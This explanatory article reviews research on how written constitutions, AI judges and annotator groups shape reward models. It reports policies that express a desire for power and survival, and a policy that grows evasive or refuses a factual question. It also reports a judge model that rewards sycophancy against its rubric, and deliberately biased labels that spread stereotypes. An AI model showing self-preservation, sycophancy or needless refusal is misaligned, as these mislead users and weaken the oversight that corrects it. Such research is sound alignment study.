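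The choice of questions also mattered. When the researchers applied the general principles to 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, the reward model improved on ordinary harmlessness and did better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models' questions and answers also differed, so this doesn't show that the AI judge was better than people.

Reward model size also made a large difference. Reward models with up to 52 billion parameters learned ordinary harmlessness fairly well from the general principles but missed most of the specific traits. Newer models of that size are much more capable, so the same threshold probably doesn't apply today. Still, the result shows that a reward model can fail to learn a preference that is present in the labels.

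Kundu and colleagues also trained policies. The policy whose reward model combined the general principles with human labels for helpfulness expressed much less desire for power and survival than one trained with the usual harmlessness constitution. Crowdworkers found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless. This comparison isolates the effect of the principles less well, because the two reward models also learned from different questions and answers.

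The general principles also made the policies less willing to express political opinions. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", the policy declined to give an opinion. Policies trained in the usual ways generally stated stronger preferences on politics, ethics and religion. None of the nine principles mentions these subjects, but several favour an AI without interests of its own, so the judge may have preferred answers in which the AI expressed no opinions.

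Instructions to people can have a similarly large effect. One policy, trained without any helpfulness labels, became increasingly evasive. Crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive replies when both replies were harmless, and their comparisons eventually counted against this policy on harmlessness. But on a separate measure of harm in replies to red-teaming, it was the most harmless of the three policies tested. The policy that seemed safest therefore depended on whether harmlessness included a willingness to engage.

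### Principles chosen by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) tested what happens when a different group of people writes the principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the estimated share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the estimated share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85% agreement in each to reach it. Even if one group is unanimous, at least 72% of the other must agree. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also removes most statements that divide the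 groups.

Anthropic (2023) published the resulting constitution, which has 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appear in the standard constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tends to encourage good behaviour, whereas the standard version more often discourages bad behaviour.

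The researchers trained one policy with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness, the prompts and the random seed. They didn't report separate tests of the reward models. The table shows some of the policies' results. The last two rows are Elo ratings calculated from people's choices between the policies' replies.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
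|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Scores for knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness hardly changed. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret, because *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the difference as barely statistically significant in one place and treats the policies as equivalent in another. Its results table also labels the rating "harmfulness" rather than "harmlessness". A gap of 22 Elo points means people would choose the higher-rated policy only about 53% of the time.

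The clearest difference was on BBQ, the test for stereotypes, where the policy trained with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one policy with each constitution, so a chance difference between the two could affect all nine results.

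The public constitution did not change which political groups the policy resembled most. Both policies matched liberal respondents better than conservative ones on OpinionQA. The policy with the public constitution matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points worse. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Declining more often could also account for some of the improvement on BBQ, where "unknown" is sometimes the right answer.

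The policy was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the policy with the standard constitution refused to answer. The researchers chose prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how common such differences were.

The political lean may have stayed the same for at least two reasons. The selection rule had removed most of the principles on which the opinion groups disagreed. The judge also applied both constitutions to answers to the same harmful prompts, and few of those answers may have differed in political stance. As in the rent-control example, a judge can't teach a preference about stance if both answers take the same one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a constitution can change a policy's politics.

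### One constitution, three AI judges

Kundu and colleagues changed the principles while using the same judge. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead gave one constitution to three judges: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

The researchers began with Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, which is much longer than the one from 2023. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and selected 89 of these for the experiments. Each of the three models then scored a set of answers on every criterion. It also ranked the answers according to the constitution. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

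r(y) = w₁ × s₁(y) + w₂ × s₂(y) + … + w₈₉ × s₈₉(y)

where s is an answer's score on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted the judge's rankings. A positive weight means that the judge tended to prefer answers with more of that quality, once the other criteria are taken into account.

One criterion was sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. It's difficult to recognise from a single answer, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The grader therefore compared the answer with new answers to the same prompt without that opinion. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so its weight should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS, but close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma.

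Gemma appeared to reward sycophancy even though the constitution it was given says not to. This is good evidence that written principles don't fully control an AI judge. It is weaker evidence about how the three judges differ, because each model apparently ranked its own answers and also scored them on the criteria. Gemma may have written different kinds of sycophantic answers, or scored sycophancy less accurately. The positive weight could also reflect a quality that often accompanies sycophancy but is missing from the rubric, such as warmth.

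### Telling the judge's values from the rubric

An AI judge can follow its instructions and still pass on its own values. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, the same judge produced different reward models from the same answers when it was given different principles. The researchers also warn that a principle such as doing what is best for humanity leaves the AI system to interpret it, and they expect that interpretation to depend on culture and on the pretraining data.

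Giving a judge opposite principles for the same pair of answers can separate the effect of the principles from the judge's own leaning. Suppose answer A recommends individual freedom and answer B recommends loyalty to family. The judge gives A a probability of 90% under a principle that favours freedom and 40% under one that favours loyalty. In log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), these are 2.20 and −0.41. Their midpoint is 0.90, and each principle moves the judge 1.30 away from it. If the principles were equally strong, a judge that responded only to them would have a midpoint of zero. This judge follows both principles but also leans towards freedom, with a midpoint equivalent to a 71% probability for A.

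The judge's lean would affect a reward model even if the constitution gave the two values equal weight. If the judge used each principle on half of the pairs, it would prefer A 65% of the time on average. A test with no principle would be a useful check, because the result should be close to 65%. The researcher would also have to swap the order of the answers, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

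AI judges vary in how well they can follow a rubric that contradicts their usual preferences, as Findeis and colleagues showed by testing GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo with reversed labels. A weak judge may fall back on its usual preferences or choose almost at random.

A fuller experiment would have several judges apply several constitutions to the same set of answers, then train a reward model on each resulting set of labels, always starting from the same base model. If the judges mostly followed the constitutions, reward models that shared a constitution would be similar, whereas if the judges mostly passed on their own values, reward models that shared a judge would be similar. The judges should also disagree more when applying a general principle, such as the good of humanity, than when judging a specific trait, such as a desire for power, because general principles leave more to interpretation.

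Treating people's labels as the correct answer would not show whether a judge followed the rubric. The judge could agree with people because it followed the rubric or because it already shared their values. It could also disagree because the people had ignored the rubric.

### Changing the weights after the labels

The rubric-based reward can also be adjusted to correct some biases without collecting new labels. When Gaebler and colleagues penalized sycophancy more heavily, policies trained with the new reward became less sensitive to whether a user claimed to like or dislike a piece of text. The policies were trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect extended to written arguments. Some sensitivity remained, partly because the graders' sycophancy scores were imprecise.

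As a more general safeguard, they also required the weight of every desirable criterion to be zero or higher and that of every undesirable one to be zero or lower. The judge's rankings could still determine how much each criterion mattered, but could not reverse its direction. The main results were similar with this restriction.

A sign constraint alone has a limited effect. If the rankings favour sycophancy, as Gemma's did, the closest permitted weight is normally zero, so the reward would stop encouraging sycophancy but would not discourage it. A developer who wanted a penalty would have to add one. The researchers left the weights for liberal and conservative arguments unconstrained, so the judge's rankings could still introduce a political lean.

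In another experiment, they changed that lean directly. Using 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. They kept the prompts, available answers and training method the same. All three policies became more conservative, including on topics they had not trained on. Their lean varied about as much across the full range of weights as it did among the existing models the researchers tested.

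This result helps to explain why the public constitution had no measurable effect on relative political lean. Gaebler and colleagues used a criterion specific to political arguments and a set of answers that varied in political content, whereas the public constitution's general principle about impartiality was applied mostly to answers about other things. The measurement also differed, since an AI judge rated how liberals and conservatives would receive each answer.

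The researchers then deliberately introduced a bias. They asked for job recommendations for people with male or female names and pronouns, comparing a job held mostly by women with one held mostly by men. They reversed a share, q, of the preferences that went against gender stereotypes. If half of the original preferences matched the stereotype, a q of 0.5 would raise that to 75%, which corresponds to a score advantage of 1.10.

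With ordinary neural reward models, more bias in the labels made the policies' recommendations more stereotypical. The bias spread to film recommendations, although the researchers had introduced it only for jobs. With rubric-based rewards, the recommendations changed little, with or without the sign constraints.

The protection seems to come from the rubric having a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits. A linear reward therefore has no direct way to learn that women should get one job and men another, though it could still learn this if another criterion correlated with the stereotype. The drawback is that the reward can't easily learn legitimate preferences outside the rubric either.

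These findings concern policies fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, chosen from a fixed set. With reinforcement learning, a policy can produce new answers during training and might learn to score well in ways the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

### Different groups of annotators

The gender experiment resembles a comparison between prejudiced and unprejudiced annotators, but the researchers simulated the prejudice. There is much less evidence from real groups. Studies often report how much groups agree, but seldom train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

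Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted models to individuals. In one experiment, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas. A language model had proposed ten dimensions on which such actions differ, such as how much they protect privacy. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about each dimension. These estimates predicted held-out choices better than estimates based on random dimensions, and they improved again when participants could correct what the model had inferred about them.

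The experiment shows that one person's choices contain usable information about their moral preferences. But it measured only small preference models, and the researchers did not train a policy or compare demographic groups. The result also depended on the AI system that proposed the dimensions, because a value missing from its list could not have its own weight.

The audit of Community Alignment by Movva and colleagues suggests how much the choice of annotators could matter. A developer could split the annotators into two equal halves by how much they like answers that emphasise sustainability. If the annotators' coefficients for this feature follow a normal distribution, the two halves would average about −0.10 and −0.46. Both halves would teach a reward model to mark sustainability down, the second more than four times as strongly. Groups based on politics or country would differ less,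 since people within each group also disagree.

On more divisive subjects, the choice of group could change which stance the reward model favors. Suppose one group supplies 70% of the labels and prefers a certain stance 80% of the time, while another supplies the rest and prefers it 30% of the time. A reward model trained only on the first group's labels would score that stance 1.39 higher than the alternative, while one trained only on the second group's would score it 0.85 lower. A model trained on all the labels would score it 0.62 higher, which matches neither group. Recruiting more people from the second group would reduce that difference even if nobody changed their mind.

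To test whether two groups of annotators produce reward models with different values, a researcher would need both groups to label the same pairs under the same instructions. Splitting an existing dataset such as PRISM by nationality wouldn't be enough, because participants started their own conversations, so each group would have different prompts and answers. The researcher would also need to compare the difference between the two groups' reward models with the difference between models trained on random halves of the annotators, since reward models can differ by chance even when the same kinds of people supplied the labels.
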